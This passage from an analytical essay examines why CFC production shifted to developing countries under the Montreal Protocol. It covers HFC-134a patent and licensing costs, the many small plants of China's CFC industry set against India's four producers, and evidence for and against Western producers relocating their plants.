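The same producers had much more trouble when they tried to make HFC-134a. Its molecule has two carbon atoms, and its fluorine atoms have to end up in particular places. One common route starts from trichloroethylene, an industrial solvent, and takes two reactions, the second of which tends to stop well before completion. Good catalysts matter much more than they do for CFC-11, and companies generally kept them secret or patented them.

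Watal cites a World Bank study which found that every producer of HFC-134a held at least one worldwide patent on making or purifying it. Even where the basic production route was free of patents, important improvements were patented. Most of these patents were recent enough to still be in force after 2010, the deadline for developing countries to phase out CFCs. South Korean companies also faced many foreign patent applications, and said the royalties were so high that the owners could not really want to sell.

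One multinational quoted an Indian company $25 million for the technology, nearly 17 times what Indian producers had paid for CFCs. Watal does not name the multinational. *A case of myopia?*, an article in the Indian environmental magazine *Down To Earth*, repeats the figure after criticizing DuPont, which could lead readers to assume DuPont was the seller, but it doesn't name the seller either. Neither source therefore supports attributing the quote to DuPont.

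It is harder to say whether the price was unreasonable. Indian producers first valued the technology at no more than $8 million, assuming that HFC-134a would sell for $4.50 per kilogram. By 1997 its price had fallen to $3 or less, and they lowered their valuation to $2 million. The $8 million was what the buyers thought they could afford, although Down To Earth presents it as the technology's "actual cost". A World Bank study had put a fair fee at between $10 million and $25 million, so the quote was at the top of that range.

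The buyers balked because the fee would have added so much to the cost of each kilogram. A plant making 5,000 tonnes a year would sell 25 million kilograms in five years, the payback period that the Indian producers assumed. Recovering a $25 million fee in that time would add $1 to the cost of each kilogram, a third of the 1997 price. A fee of $1.5 million, as for CFCs, would add 6 cents. By comparison, South Korea paid $21.4 million in royalties for all its foreign environmental technologies in 1994, 36 in total.

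The seller offered two cheaper options, a joint venture in which the multinational would hold the majority and a license that restricted exports. The Indian company refused both. Watal concludes that technology owners wanted to recover their research costs and keep future competitors out of the market. Both motives are plausible, and research costs alone do not easily explain a restriction on exports. But her evidence on prices and terms comes largely from the Indian industry, which was asking the Multilateral Fund for more money and had good reason to portray the sellers as greedy.

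Export restrictions were unusual in technology licenses of the time. Of the 168 Japanese technologies that South Korean companies licensed in 1994, across all industries, only seven came with a ban on use in exported products. If that was typical, the owners of HFC-134a technology were unusually protective, perhaps because they had just seen India build too many CFC plants.

According to industry sources quoted by Watal, China and Russia had each developed a process for making HFC-227ea, a replacement for halons in fire protection. But an American company held a patent on its composition and use and had filed in both countries, so they could make the gas but not market it. India and China also objected to the Multilateral Fund's rule that it would pay for local research only if a country gave up any later claim to money for buying technology in the same sector. Both thought this too risky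 and went ahead without the fund's help.

During the treaty negotiations, India asked for a rule that would force companies to share their technology. According to an opinion article in The Hindu, the chief American negotiator, Richard Benedick, later recalled that industrialized countries regarded this as "environmental blackmail". The article says the proposal failed after China softened its position.

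*Cooling India with Less Warming* (2014), by the environmental policy institute IGSD, argues, on the contrary, that patents have historically not stopped developing countries from expanding chemical production, because the grace period gives patents time to expire and companies can find other routes, such as licenses and mergers. The later history of HFC-134a partly supports this. Two Indian CFC producers, SRF and Navin Fluorine, helped pay for research that began in 1993–94 at a government institute in Hyderabad. By 2015 SRF was making HFC-134a with Indian technology, although it was still the only company in the country to do so. According to a summary by the law firm TPM, Indian authorities were investigating at least six Chinese producers in the early 2020s for selling HFC-134a too cheaply.

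The barrier was therefore temporary, but it lasted too long for companies that had to choose a replacement for CFCs in the 1990s. Down To Earth's *The gas game* argues that the cost of HFC-134a technology, which the Multilateral Fund would not cover, pushed developing countries towards HCFCs, which many of their producers already knew how to make.

HFO-1234yf, which has since begun to replace HFC-134a in car air conditioners, had the same kind of barrier. C2ES (2017), an American climate research group, puts its price at $75 to $80 per kilogram, about ten times that of HFC-134a, and attributes this to the small number of producers, small plants, a complex process and patents. It estimates production costs, excluding labour and overheads, at only $7.80 to $15.61 per kilogram. Labour and overheads could hardly account for the difference, so most of it probably came from patents and the lack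 of competition rather than the difficulty of the chemistry.

Many other substitutes had no such barriers. Indian aerosol makers could replace CFCs with hydrocarbon propellants from a state-owned company for a third to half the price, and makers of soft foam could use methylene chloride, a common solvent. The case of HCFC-141b, used in insulating foam, is less clear. According to the Indian studies in Jha and Hoffmann, its technology is simple and free of patents, but the South Korean study lists it among the products for which foreign companies were seeking patents. Both may be right, because a patent applies only in the countries that grant it.

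### Could anyone enter?

The small number of producing countries suggests that CFCs were not so easy to start making. In 1990 UNEP found that only a few developing countries had plants and that the rest depended entirely on imports. In 1997 still only ten Article 5 countries made CFCs, and in several of these the industry had begun with Western subsidiaries or affiliates. Jha and Hoffmann name only China, India and South Korea as countries where locally owned companies dominated production.

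Raw materials explain part of this. Producers make carbon tetrachloride by combining chlorine with methane or related compounds, and chlorine is a poisonous gas that companies prefer to use close to where they make it. A country without a chlorine industry had to import large amounts of carbon tetrachloride. By the panel's figures, South Korea's 4,633 tonnes of CFC-11 in 1994 would have taken 5,300 to 5,800 tonnes of it. Importing the CFC itself made more sense than shipping a heavier raw material. The panel found in 2019 that only China, India, Japan and Russia had sites that made both carbon tetrachloride and fluorine chemicals.

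Fluorspar, the mineral used to make hydrogen fluoride, was less of a constraint. According to Down To Earth, Chinese makers of HCFCs had an advantage because China has its own deposits, while Indian companies imported the mineral and paid a customs duty of $50 per tonne. The duty can't have mattered much for CFC-11. A tonne of CFC-11 takes roughly a third of a tonne of fluorspar, so the duty added about 1.7 cents per kilogram. It added nearly three times as much to the cost of HCFC-22, which needs more fluorine.

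The short list of countries that made CFCs is weak evidence that the barriers to production were high, because companies elsewhere may have lacked a reason to start as much as the ability. Thailand had a fast-growing electronics industry and rapidly increased its imports of ozone-depleting substances until 1993, yet it never made any. CFCs were cheap, and the established producers had capacity to spare. After 1987, a new plant would also eventually have to close under the treaty.

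The list shows that entry was easy for companies in countries with a chlorine industry, some experience with fluorine and a home market large enough to absorb the output. India and South Korea fitted that description reasonably well. China also had its own fluorspar and much faster-growing demand for refrigerators.

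## The new industries in China and India

China and India both had the raw materials, skills and customers needed for a CFC industry. India had four main producers, all private companies, while China had 37, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's *China*, a news item from the early years of the country's phase-out.

| | China | India |
|---|---|---|
| CFC producers | 37 | 4 |
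| CFC output in 1998 | about 55,000 tonnes | at most 26,000 tonnes |
| Output per producer | about 1,500 tonnes | at most 6,500 tonnes |
| Intended market | mostly domestic | mostly foreign |

China's CFC production peaked in 1998 at 55,000 tonnes, according to *A contribution to avert*, a reprint of a 2007 announcement by the Brazilian environmental group Pick-upau. UNEP recorded 80,900 tonnes that year for three Asian developing countries, including China. This leaves about 26,000 tonnes for India and one other country, presumably South Korea, so India produced at most that amount.

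### Demand in China

China's consumption of ozone-depleting substances grew by more than 12% a year between 1986 and 1997, according to the World Bank (2014), which managed much of the country's phase-out. Consumption reached 87,600 tonnes in 1997. Growth of 12% a year would have multiplied it by about 3.5 over those eleven years, so it must have been about 25,000 tonnes in 1986.

This was roughly the pace of the whole economy, which Zhao and Ortolano say grew by 12% a year under the five-year plan for 1991 to 1995. The refrigerator industry was booming, and every new factory increased demand for both of the main gases, CFC-12 for the cooling circuit and CFC-11 for the insulating foam.

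China's CFC customers included fewer than 40 refrigerator manufacturers in 1998, but more than 1,000 small companies that made foam. Many of the foam companies belonged to township governments or village committees and sold only to local customers. Cigarette makers also used CFC-11, to puff up tobacco so that each cigarette needed less leaf. UNIDO's *Project Completion Report for Tobacco Sector Plan for CFC-11 Phase-out in China* lists 73 production lines for this in 58 factories. Foam was by far the largest use of CFC-11. When China agreed limits for 2004, foam makers got 11,666 of the 13,100 tonnes allowed nationally, and cigarette makers got 500.

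Substitutes did little to slow this growth. The World Bank found that they could not compete with CFCs and halons, either because users worried about safety or because supply was too limited. Meanwhile, producing CFCs and halons was becoming more profitable.

The growth rate may be somewhat too high. Until 1997 China's environmental agency relied on industrial ministries for its data, and Zhao and Ortolano report that the ministries' figures were often inaccurate and late. The ministries also had a reason to exaggerate, because industries with higher consumption could claim more from the Multilateral Fund. Exaggeration in the 1990s would make growth since 1986 look faster than it was. But it could hardly account for most of a 3.5-fold increase, especially since the sectors that used the chemicals were visibly booming.

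### From importer to exporter

CFC production grew even faster than consumption. In 1986 the three Asian producers with complete records, including China, made 15,100 tonnes in total. China therefore made at most that much, and its output rose at least 3.6-fold by 1998.

For much of this period Chinese plants could not meet demand. Imports of ozone-depleting substances were still rising in 1992 and 1993. Zhao and Ortolano found that net imports began to fall only in 1994 and 1995, when domestic production increased.

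A rough calculation separates the effect of rising demand from that of replacing imports. Suppose that CFC consumption grew by 12% a year from 1991 to 1997, like consumption of all ozone-depleting substances over the longer period. It would then have multiplied by 1.97. Over the same six years, imports fell from 40% of consumption to 5%, so the domestic producers' share of the home market rose from 60% to 95%. This multiplies output by a further 1.58:

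1.97 × 1.58 = 3.1

Output for the home market would thus have tripled, and rising demand would have contributed more than the replacement of imports. The Chinese industry would therefore probably have grown a great deal even if foreign suppliers had stayed open. In Article 5 countries as a group, replacing imports contributed more than rising demand.

The Chinese government did not expect growth on this scale. Its 1993 plan for phasing out ozone-depleting substances set voluntary targets for 1996, but consumption that year was 65% above target and production was 94% above. Since production exceeded its target by more, the planners seem to have underestimated how quickly Chinese plants would replace imports and find customers abroad.

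Most of those foreign customers were in South-East Asia. Chinese exports rose after industrialized countries stopped making halons in 1994 and CFCs in 1996, so China was taking over markets that established producers had left. According to the World Bank, China produced 95,800 tonnes of ozone-depleting substances in 1997, 8,200 more than it consumed. Zhao and Ortolano call it a net exporter of halons that year, while CFC imports continued on a small scale, so the overall surplus doesn't show that China had become a net exporter of CFCs.

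China produced an average of 47,004 ODP tonnes of CFCs a year from 1995 to 1997, according to the UNEP Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, and this average later became its legal limit. It was 43% of CFC production in Article 5 countries and about 30% of the world's, compared with China's 34% share for all ozone-depleting substances. In 1998 China's share of world CFC production reached about 37%, because its output peaked while output elsewhere was falling.

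Production peaked at 55,000 tonnes, one year too late to raise the limit. That output was about 8,000 tonnes more than the treaty would allow once the freeze began in July 1999. Production fell to 45,000 tonnes that year, just within the limit.

### Fourteen plants

China agreed in 1999 to close its CFC industry in return for payments from the Multilateral Fund. The plan for that year listed 14 plants whose equipment the government would dismantle. The UNEP Technology and Economic Assessment Panel gives the capacity of each, and the names below mostly follow the panel's spelling.

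| Plant | Location | Product | Capacity (tonnes a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dongyue Chemical | Shandong | CFC-12 | 5,000 |
| Huiang Chemical Plant | Guangdong | CFC-11 (1,000), CFC-12 (3,000) | 4,000 |
| Zigong Fujiang Chemical Plant | Sichuan | CFC-11 (1,500), CFC-12 (1,000) | 2,500 |
| Shanzhou Chemical Plant | Shaanxi | CFC-12 | 2,000 |
| Hebi Chemical Plant No. 1 | Henan | CFC-12 | 1,500 |
| Wiling Chemical Plant | Guizhou | CFC-12 | 1,500 |
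| Longwei Floro-Chem Plant No. 1 | Hebei | CFC-12 (two lines) | 1,080 |
| Yiang Chlor-Alkali Chemical | Hunan | CFC-12 | 1,000 |
| Shuguang Chemical Plant | Shanghai | CFC-12, CFC-113 | 1,000 |
| Linhai Jianxin Chemical Plant | Zhejiang | CFC-12 | 800 |
| Baotou Chemical Plant No. 1 | Inner Mongolia | CFC-12 | 700 |
| Jianhu Phosphine Fertilizer Plant | Jiangsu | CFC-12 | 500 |
| Zhaoqing Chemical | Guangdong | CFC-12 | 500 |
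| Linhai Shuiyang Chemical Plant | Zhejiang | CFC-12 | 500 |
| Total | | | 22,580 |

The 14 plants had a combined capacity of 22,580 tonnes a year, an average of 1,613 tonnes each. Two fairly large plants raised the average, and the median was only 1,040 tonnes. Dongyue's single line could make as much as the seven smallest plants combined.

Dutch production offers a rough comparison with Western plants. Akzo was the only Dutch company on the American trade association's 1981 list, so it probably made all of the nearly 15,000 tonnes that the Netherlands still produced in 1997. That was as much as nine average plants on the Chinese list could make. Matching Dutch output before the cuts would have taken 26. The Dutch total may include more than one plant, but Soviet plants were also much larger than the Chinese average. The Soviet Union built two in the early 1980s with a capacity of 30,000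 tonnes a year, though it is unclear whether that figure is for each plant or for both together. Even if it is for both, each plant was about nine times the size of the average one on the Chinese list.

The other producers were not much bigger than these 14 plants, even though the government may well have closed the weakest first. If the 14 were among the 37 counted by the International Institute of Refrigeration, 23 remained. Even if those 23 had made all 55,000 tonnes in 1998, they would have averaged only about 2,400 tonnes each.

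Fifteen of the 18 production lines made CFC-12, and the only two for CFC-11 were at plants that also had a CFC-12 line. One reason may be that CFC-12 was easier for a small factory with inexperienced staff to make. The panel says that a plant can quite easily make only CFC-12, whereas making pure CFC-11 takes a well-run facility. But China also used a lot of CFC-11 for foam, so either the producers not on the list made much more of it or foam makers bought it abroad.

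Some of the names suggest how producers got into the business. A chlor-alkali works, like the one in Hunan, already makes chlorine, which is used to make carbon tetrachloride. The plant in Jiangsu was apparently a phosphate fertilizer factory ("phosphine" looks like a mistranslation). Phosphate rock contains fluorine, so such a factory may have had some experience with fluorine compounds. For both, CFCs would have been a sideline close to their main business.

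It is less clear who founded the plants. Many carry the name of a city or county, which would fit local state ownership, then common in Chinese industry. Zhao and Ortolano don't say who set up the CFC plants, and the township and village ownership they describe applied to small and medium-sized companies such as the foam makers. They report that most producers of ozone-depleting substances were new when Chinese ministries began to debate the treaty in the late 1980s. The Ministry of Chemical Industry was alarmed at the thought of closing factories that had just opened.

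### Halon 1211

CFCs made up only about half of China's ozone problem. The rest was mostly halon 1211, a gas used in fire extinguishers. Its molecule is CFC-12 with a bromine atom in place of one of the two chlorine atoms, which raises the ozone-depleting potential from 1 to 3.

| China's average output, 1995–97 | ODP tonnes | Actual tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| CFCs | 47,004 | about 47,000 |
| Halons | 40,993 | at most about 13,700 |

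The figure of 13,700 tonnes is 40,993 divided by 3, the ozone-depleting potential of halon 1211. China also made some halon 1301, which has a potential of 10, so the actual halon tonnage was lower. China therefore made at least three times as much CFC as halon by weight, but halons accounted for 47% of the combined ozone damage.

The World Bank's figures are given only in "tons", but these are almost certainly ODP tonnes. Its 1997 total for all ozone-depleting substances, 95,800 tonnes, is close to the combined total for CFCs and halons in ODP tonnes (about 88,000) but well above the same total in actual tonnes (about 61,000).

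China probably became a net exporter of halons before 1997, the year that Zhao and Ortolano give. From 1995 to 1997 it consumed an average of 34,187 ODP tonnes of halons a year, about 6,800 less than it produced, which means net exports of about 20,400 tonnes over the three years. If all of these exports had been in 1997, they would have been two and a half times China's net exports of all ozone-depleting substances that year. A start in 1995 or 1996 is more likely, and would also fit the halon phase-out in industrialized countries, which left buyers looking for a new supplier from 1994.

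Halon plants were attractive targets for regulators. Closing a plant that made 1,000 tonnes of halon 1211 a year would remove 3,000 ODP tonnes, more than the capacity of 12 of the 14 CFC plants. This is why the World Bank chose halons for its first industry-wide phase-out in China.

### India's four companies

India's CFC manufacturers were much easier to list. Trellis, a news site on business and the environment, names the top four as Chemplast Sanmar, Gujarat Fluorochemicals, Mafatlal Industries and SRF. The Mafatlal business is now Navin Fluorine.

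Of India's four later CFC producers, only Navin Fluorine is known to have made CFCs by 1981. The American trade association listed one other Indian producer that year, Agis Chemical Industries, which is not among the four. The other three, Chemplast Sanmar, Gujarat Fluorochemicals and SRF, therefore probably began making CFCs during the 1980s, or at least became significant producers then. This fits Watal's finding that Indian producers were buying CFC technology late in the decade. Indian output rose from about 1,300 tonnes in 1981 to as much as 26,000 in 1998, possibly a twentyfold increase.

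If the companies had met their goal of exporting about 70% of production, they would have sold up to 18,000 tonnes abroad in 1998 and at most about 8,000 at home. China's domestic market took nearly all the CFCs that local plants could make.

As industrialized countries gave up CFCs, the remaining buyers were developing countries. Indian companies had to compete there with the last European plants and, in South-East Asia, with Chinese exporters. The Indian government later banned CFC exports to industrialized countries and required a quota for exports to other members of the treaty, according to the Ministry of Environment & Forests' *Roadmap for Phase-out of HCFCs in India* (2009).

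In the mid-1990s, the four companies reported using no more than half of their capacity. If that was still true in 1998, they could have made up to about 50,000 tonnes a year, almost as much as the whole Chinese industry produced at its peak.

The Indian producers may have overstated how much of their capacity was idle. They were asking for compensation at the time and could hope for more if they pointed to expensive plants standing idle. Some of these plants may also have been making other chemicals when they weren't making CFCs. The ministry later planned to ask the Multilateral Fund for money to close HCFC swing plants, and a swing plant that made no CFCs for half the year could have spent that time making HCFC-22, for which demand was growing quickly. Still, Töpfer's 1999 warning about excess capacity worldwide suggests that the Indian companies did have surplus capacity.

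### Why dozens in one country and four in the other

China's larger market can't explain why it had more CFC producers than India. If Indian producers had been as small as Chinese ones, India would have needed about 17 of them to make 26,000 tonnes. The main question is why Chinese companies were so small.

Part of the answer may lie in how companies obtained the technology. A fee like the $1.5 million that Indian producers paid is easy to bear for a large plant and very hard for a small one. Suppose that each buyer paid this fee and wanted to recover it within five years:

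| Annual output | Output in five years | Fee per kilogram |
|---|---|---|
| 6,000 tonnes | 30 million kg | 5 cents |
| 1,600 tonnes | 8 million kg | 19 cents |
| 500 tonnes | 2.5 million kg | 60 cents |

A company that had paid for foreign technology had good reason to build a large plant. The owners of China's 500-tonne plants could hardly have afforded it, so they probably used cheaper domestic know-how. This is only an inference, but the process was old, public and free of patents.

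The companies' choice of market also affected plant size. An exporter has to match foreign prices after paying for shipping, which favours large plants. A small Chinese plant could sell to nearby foam makers or refrigerator repairers. China was short of CFCs until the mid-1990s, so the plant's high costs mattered less because its customers would otherwise have had to find an importer.

Raw materials were also easier to find across China, which had its own fluorspar. The 14 plants on the 1999 list were in 12 provinces and regions, including remote ones such as Guizhou and Inner Mongolia. The World Bank describes the industries that made and used these chemicals as widely dispersed.

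China did not effectively stop new producers from starting. By 1997 the central government had issued about 30 policies and regulations on ozone-depleting substances, most of which were meant to keep new enterprises from making or using them. But Zhao and Ortolano found that these measures had little influence. Most were circulars, which rank lowest among Chinese legal documents, and they generally set no penalties. The government also provided no money to enforce them.

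China's existing rules on environmental impact assessment might have worked better. They required an assessment for any new or expanded factory, so the National Environmental Protection Agency could have told its local bureaus to reject new CFC plants at that stage. But when it wrote to the bureaus about assessments in 1995, it asked them only to simplify the procedure for projects that reduced the use of ozone-depleting substances. Zhao and Ortolano's explanation is that the office running the agency's ozone programme had no authority over impact assessments and wanted to play them down because they delayed its own projects.

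Economic reform made the problem worse. Since 1978 the government had been reducing its role in running companies, so the industrial ministries had less and less access to them. Because the ministries no longer directed the factories in their sectors, they could not easily keep count of them or stop new ones from opening.

India's industrial licensing policy may partly explain why the country had only four CFC producers. Until 1991 companies needed a government licence to build most large factories, which generally kept the number of competitors down. If officials did restrict entry to the CFC industry, they weren't very strict, because they let companies build about twice as much capacity as they could use. India's ozone rules came too late to explain the small number of producers. They banned new CFC capacity only from January 2000, long after the industry had taken shape.

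No single cause stands out. The technology fee and the plan to export can explain why Indian companies built large plants, and the shortage of CFCs can explain why small Chinese plants survived. Weak regulation explains why the number of small plants kept growing even after the Chinese government had decided to phase out CFCs.

### Policing four companies or thirty-seven

India had only four producers, which made the industry much easier to regulate and negotiate with than if there had been dozens. The ministry published draft rules in 1998 and sent them to the industry for comment. The final rules, issued in 2000, required every producer to register and limited each one's output to a "base level" that shrank on a fixed schedule. The government had to set only four limits and check four sets of books. It also advised banks not to finance new producers. Trellis reports that all four companies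 later agreed with the government and UNEP to make their remaining production less polluting.

India still faced difficulties despite having only four producers. Each supplied a large part of the country's CFCs, which gave it some influence in negotiations with the government, and together they could lobby for compensation. Swing plants also had to be monitored after they stopped making CFCs, because they could easily restart. India's CFC users were as scattered as China's. The ministry's strategy repeatedly mentions small and "tiny" enterprises outside the organized economy, which an agreement with the four producers could not cover.

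In China the government first had to find out who was making what. The industrial ministries collected the data, but some knew little about production in their own sectors. The local environmental protection bureaus were better placed to check because they normally enforced pollution rules, but the national agency had left them out of the ozone programme. The agency said this kept management simple, but some bureaus suspected that it wanted to keep control of the money from the Multilateral Fund.

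The agency changed its approach in February 1997, when it told the bureaus to monitor the CFC phase-out. The bureaus began to inspect companies and send it their own figures, which the agency could compare with those from the ministries. Shanghai's authorities had already been working on the phase-out since 1993.

China's large number of producers also undermined the first foreign aid projects. Between 1993 and 1995 the Multilateral Fund approved three World Bank projects in China, the third of which paid for phase-outs one company at a time. The bank later judged this method slow and expensive, and it gave no control over national totals. If the government paid a plant in Zhejiang to stop making 800 tonnes a year, a plant in another province could add 800 tonnes and sell to the same customers. India prevented this with a ban on new capacity and four production limits. China needed a national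 limit and a way to divide it among all 37 producers.

The size of the plants also affected the work of closing them. Shutting one average Indian company would have removed up to 6,500 tonnes of CFCs a year. To remove as much in China, inspectors would have had to close six plants of the median size on the 1999 list, probably in several provinces, and make sure all six stayed closed.

Yet small producers had little bargaining power. A producer with a 500-tonne plant made less than 1% of China's CFCs, so it could not threaten the country's supply or hold out for a special price to close. The Chinese government later took advantage of this by making producers compete for closure funding.

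## Did Western producers move their plants abroad?

Small local companies dominated China's CFC industry, but Western producers already had subsidiaries in several other developing countries. Another possible explanation for the shift, the relocation hypothesis, is that these producers faced limits at home and moved CFC output to their own subsidiaries and joint ventures in countries with later deadlines. Economists call a country that attracts polluting industries through weak rules a "pollution haven", and the grace period could have turned any Article 5 country into one.

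A company can relocate production in this sense without shipping a reactor overseas, by closing a plant at home and making more at its foreign plant. But output abroad has to rise because of the limits at home. If a subsidiary keeps running as before while its parent's other plants close, its market share will grow, although no production has moved.

### Four explanations and their predictions

Three other developments are easy to confuse with the relocation of CFC plants. Local companies may start making CFCs on their own. Western plants may stay open and export to developing countries. Or the factories that use CFCs may move. For example, a foam maker that moves from Hong Kong to Guangdong will then need CFC-11 there, and may buy it from a Chinese company.

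| Explanation | Where CFC output should grow | Who should own the growing plants | Expected trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relocation of CFC plants | Countries where established producers had affiliates | Established producers | Affiliates export to the parent company's old customers |
| Independent local entry | Countries with raw materials and a large market | Local companies | Developing countries import fewer CFCs |
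| Exports from remaining Western plants | Nowhere in the developing world | – | Developing countries keep importing CFCs |
| Relocation of CFC users | Near the users' new factories | Anyone | Developing countries export more foam, refrigerators and similar goods |

From 1996, the treaty prevented companies from moving CFC production abroad and shipping the output home. It counted imports as consumption, and industrialized countries could consume no new CFCs apart from narrow exemptions. A DuPont affiliate in Mexico therefore could not legally replace a closed American plant as a supplier to American customers, and could sell only to developing countries.

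CFC users had more freedom, because CFCs inside finished goods do not count as imports under the treaty. The UNEP Technology and Economic Assessment Panel notes that Article 5 countries legally exported CFC-11 to industrialized countries in appliances and refrigerated containers. It names China, Thailand, South Korea, Brazil and Mexico as large exporters of such goods. A refrigerator factory could therefore move to Thailand and keep its foreign customers. In 1998 governments recommended new measures to limit exports of products that need CFCs, according to *Vienna Convention COP 5 and Montreal Protocol MOP 11* (1999), Earth Negotiations Bulletin's report on the parties' meeting in Beijing.

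### The Latin American affiliates

Most of the established producers' affiliates in developing countries were in Latin America. The table shows the affiliates on the Chemical Manufacturers Association's list for 1981 and what later happened to production in each country.

| Country | Affiliates in 1981 (parent company) | Later CFC production |
|---|---|---|
| Mexico | Quimobásicos (Allied), Halocarburos (DuPont) | About 11,200 tonnes a year in 1995–97; ended by 2006 |
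| Brazil | Du Pont do Brasil, Hoechst do Brasil | Ended by December 1999 |
| Argentina | Ducilo (DuPont) | Agreed to end by 2008 |
| Venezuela | Produven (Ugine Kuhlmann) | Limit of 4,400 tonnes in 2004; agreed to end by 2007 |

All six affiliates also appear in the Chemical Manufacturers Association's *1980 World Production and Sales of Fluorocarbons FC-11 and FC-12* (1981). They existed at least seven years before the treaty, so the companies cannot have set them up to escape it. The lists don't give founding dates, so some might have been a response to the American aerosol ban of 1978. In Argentina, DuPont's affiliate outlasted both local producers, Tool Research and I.R.A.

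The companies could still have expanded these plants after 1987, but Latin American output fell by a third between 1986 and 1998. The region's share of world production rose fivefold over the same period, from less than 3% to more than 13%, because output elsewhere fell much faster. The larger share therefore does not mean that production moved to Latin America.

Brazil's record fits especially badly with the idea that Western producers moved their plants abroad. The Brazilian government told the Beijing meeting that the country's CFC production had ended, ten years before the treaty required it. Brazil would have been an obvious choice if DuPont or Hoechst had wanted to keep making CFCs abroad, because it had a large domestic market and existing plants.

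Mexico is the strongest evidence that Western producers moved their plants abroad. Quimobásicos, Allied's current or former partner there, sold 1,400 tonnes of CFCs in Mexico in 2003 and exported 7,000 tonnes to Latin America and Asia, according to Inter Press Service. Exports made up five-sixths of its sales, as we would expect if it had taken over a multinational's foreign customers. *Mexico*, an International Institute of Refrigeration news item on the plant's closure, quotes the environment minister's estimate that the closure would reduce world CFC output by 12% and Latin American output by 60%.

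Even so, Mexico produced much less than China. The panel gives Mexico's legal limit for 2003 as 12,355 tonnes, including an extra 10% of the country's 1995–97 average for supplying other Article 5 countries. The average was therefore 12,355 ÷ 1.1 = 11,232 tonnes, about a quarter of China's 47,004. If Mexico had made nothing in 1986, its growth would still have been only a sixth of the 65,800 tonnes that China and the two other Asian producers added by 1998. Its real growth must have been smaller, since it had two producers in 1981.

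The 1981 list also doesn't show who owned the plants in the 1990s. Parent companies may have sold their shares to local partners by then. If Allied did so in Mexico, even the growth of Quimobásicos would be local expansion rather than relocation.

Outside Latin America, the British company ICI had a South African affiliate, African Explosives & Chemical Industries. It can't have contributed much to the shift, because South Africa, Romania and North Korea together reported about 11,700 tonnes in 1986 and almost nothing in 1998. Missing reports may explain part of this drop.

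### Ownership in Asia

All the growth came from Asia, where local companies dominated production. India's four producers were Indian companies. None of the 14 Chinese plants on the 1999 closure list carried the name of an established producer, and half of them could make no more than about 1,000 tonnes a year. A multinational moving production to China is unlikely to have built a plant that small, and even less likely to have built dozens. Some foreign ownership is possible, since a joint venture can have a local name, but it would have to be very widespread to change the conclusion that local companies dominated.

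Foreign companies sold technology to India's producers in the late 1980s, but this was not relocation, because the Indian buyers controlled the plants and kept the profits. A pledge by Western companies not to sell CFC technology would probably have slowed the shift only slightly, because the manufacturing process was old and public, and South Korea had developed its own version.

The companies' own production survey, AFEAS, allows another test. Its American predecessor counted production by subsidiaries and joint ventures together with that of their parent companies. If AFEAS did the same, it would still have counted production that moved from a parent to its affiliate.

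Suppose that such affiliates had made all of the Article 5 countries' CFCs in 1997. The survey would then have covered those 110,000 tonnes as well as about 34,000 tonnes from industrialized countries:

(110,000 + 34,000) ÷ 159,000 = 91%

Coverage was about 90% in 1990 and would hardly have changed if Western producers had moved production to affiliates that kept reporting. Instead, it fell to roughly half by 1993 and kept falling. This is strong evidence against large-scale relocation, although affiliates might have stopped reporting, which would weaken it. The drop doesn't show by itself that local companies were expanding, because coverage would also have fallen if they had kept output constant while Western plants closed.

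The movement of CFC users is harder to measure. Two of the 14 Chinese plants were in Guangdong, the province next to Hong Kong. They had a fifth of the total capacity and two-fifths of the capacity for CFC-11, the gas that foam makers mostly used. This might reflect demand from factories that had moved there, although two plants are too few to conclude much from. Since most of China's foam companies were small and local, foreign investors probably accounted for only part of the growth in demand.

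### Supplying developing countries from home

Established producers could keep selling CFCs to developing countries without moving. After the 1996 phase-out, each industrialized country could still produce up to 15% of its 1986 output for the basic domestic needs of Article 5 countries. The industrialized countries other than Russia had made about 911,000 tonnes in 1986, so their combined allowance was about 137,000 tonnes a year. Article 5 countries consumed 139,900 tonnes in 1997, and Western and Japanese plants could legally have supplied almost all of it.

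They made only about 34,000 tonnes that year, a quarter of what the treaty allowed. The United States made 739 tonnes, although 15% of its 1986 output would have been about 47,000 tonnes. The 1992 EPA rule had allowed this trade, and EPA (1994) proposed to make these exports easier.

This is a serious problem for the relocation hypothesis, because a company that did not want to use an existing plant for these sales had little reason to expand another one abroad. Lower costs or less public criticism might have made a foreign plant more attractive. In that case output in Brazil should have grown, but it ended early.

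Exports from the remaining Western plants explain the CFCs that developing countries still imported. Article 5 countries' net imports were 29,800 tonnes in 1997, close to the 34,000 tonnes that those plants made. But these exports can't explain why developing countries' own production grew. The exports were shrinking, and local production was replacing them.

Another rule let countries transfer production allowances to one another for "industrial rationalization", which meant concentrating output in fewer plants. One country's limit rose by as much as the other's fell, so a transfer did not increase the total the two could make. A company did not need a transfer to expand in an Article 5 country, because those countries faced no CFC freeze until July 1999.

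Transfers may instead have moved production within Europe. The Netherlands produced 14,844 tonnes in 1997, more than twice its own 15% allowance of about 6,400 tonnes. If it complied with the treaty, the other 8,500 tonnes or so must have been made for exempted essential uses or under allowances from other countries. Akzo did not necessarily make the whole amount, because DuPont's Dutch affiliate was also on the 1981 list.

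The Beijing meeting limited each industrialized country's production for basic domestic needs to its actual production for this purpose in 1995–97, adjusted for any transfers. The limit was to fall in 2003, 2005 and 2007, and production was to end by 2010. Because companies had used so little of the old allowance, the new limit cut what they could make by about three-quarters. This prevented them from returning to the trade later, for instance if Chinese producers closed and prices rose.

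China opposed tightening these rules, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, although its exporters competed with European plants. China may have wanted to protect the extra allowance that Article 5 countries had for supplying one another. The panel reports that most European plants had stopped making CFCs by 2000 and that one continued until 2009. That plant was probably in the Netherlands, given how much of the remaining production was there, but this is a guess.

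### How much relocation can explain

Western companies kept making some harmful products abroad after they stopped at home. DuPont made lead additives for gasoline in New Jersey for export, even though the United States had banned them. Multinational Monitor (1991) reported that DuPont then closed that plant but continued production in Mexico. The Mexican plant was already operating, so DuPont may not have moved production there.

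Methyl bromide, a pesticide that also depletes ozone, is a closer parallel. At the Beijing meeting, an Israeli environmental group said that Israeli and Chinese companies were working together to produce more of it. Developing countries did not have to freeze production until 2002, and China had not ratified the amendment that brought the pesticide under the treaty, according to Zhao and Ortolano. A Western CFC producer could have looked for a similar partner.

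The most direct accusation against DuPont comes from *Du Pont*, an undated attack on the company's environmental record. It quotes a 1992 newspaper advertisement in which DuPont promised to stop selling CFCs as soon as possible, but only in "US and other developed countries". That left DuPont free to keep selling them elsewhere, but the wording doesn't show whether those CFCs would come from American plants or foreign affiliates, and *Du Pont* names no plant that the company moved. Its claim that consumption in developing countries was "radically increasing" is misleading for CFCs, because total consumption in Article 5 countries rose by only 7% from 1986 to 1997, despite rapid growth in China.

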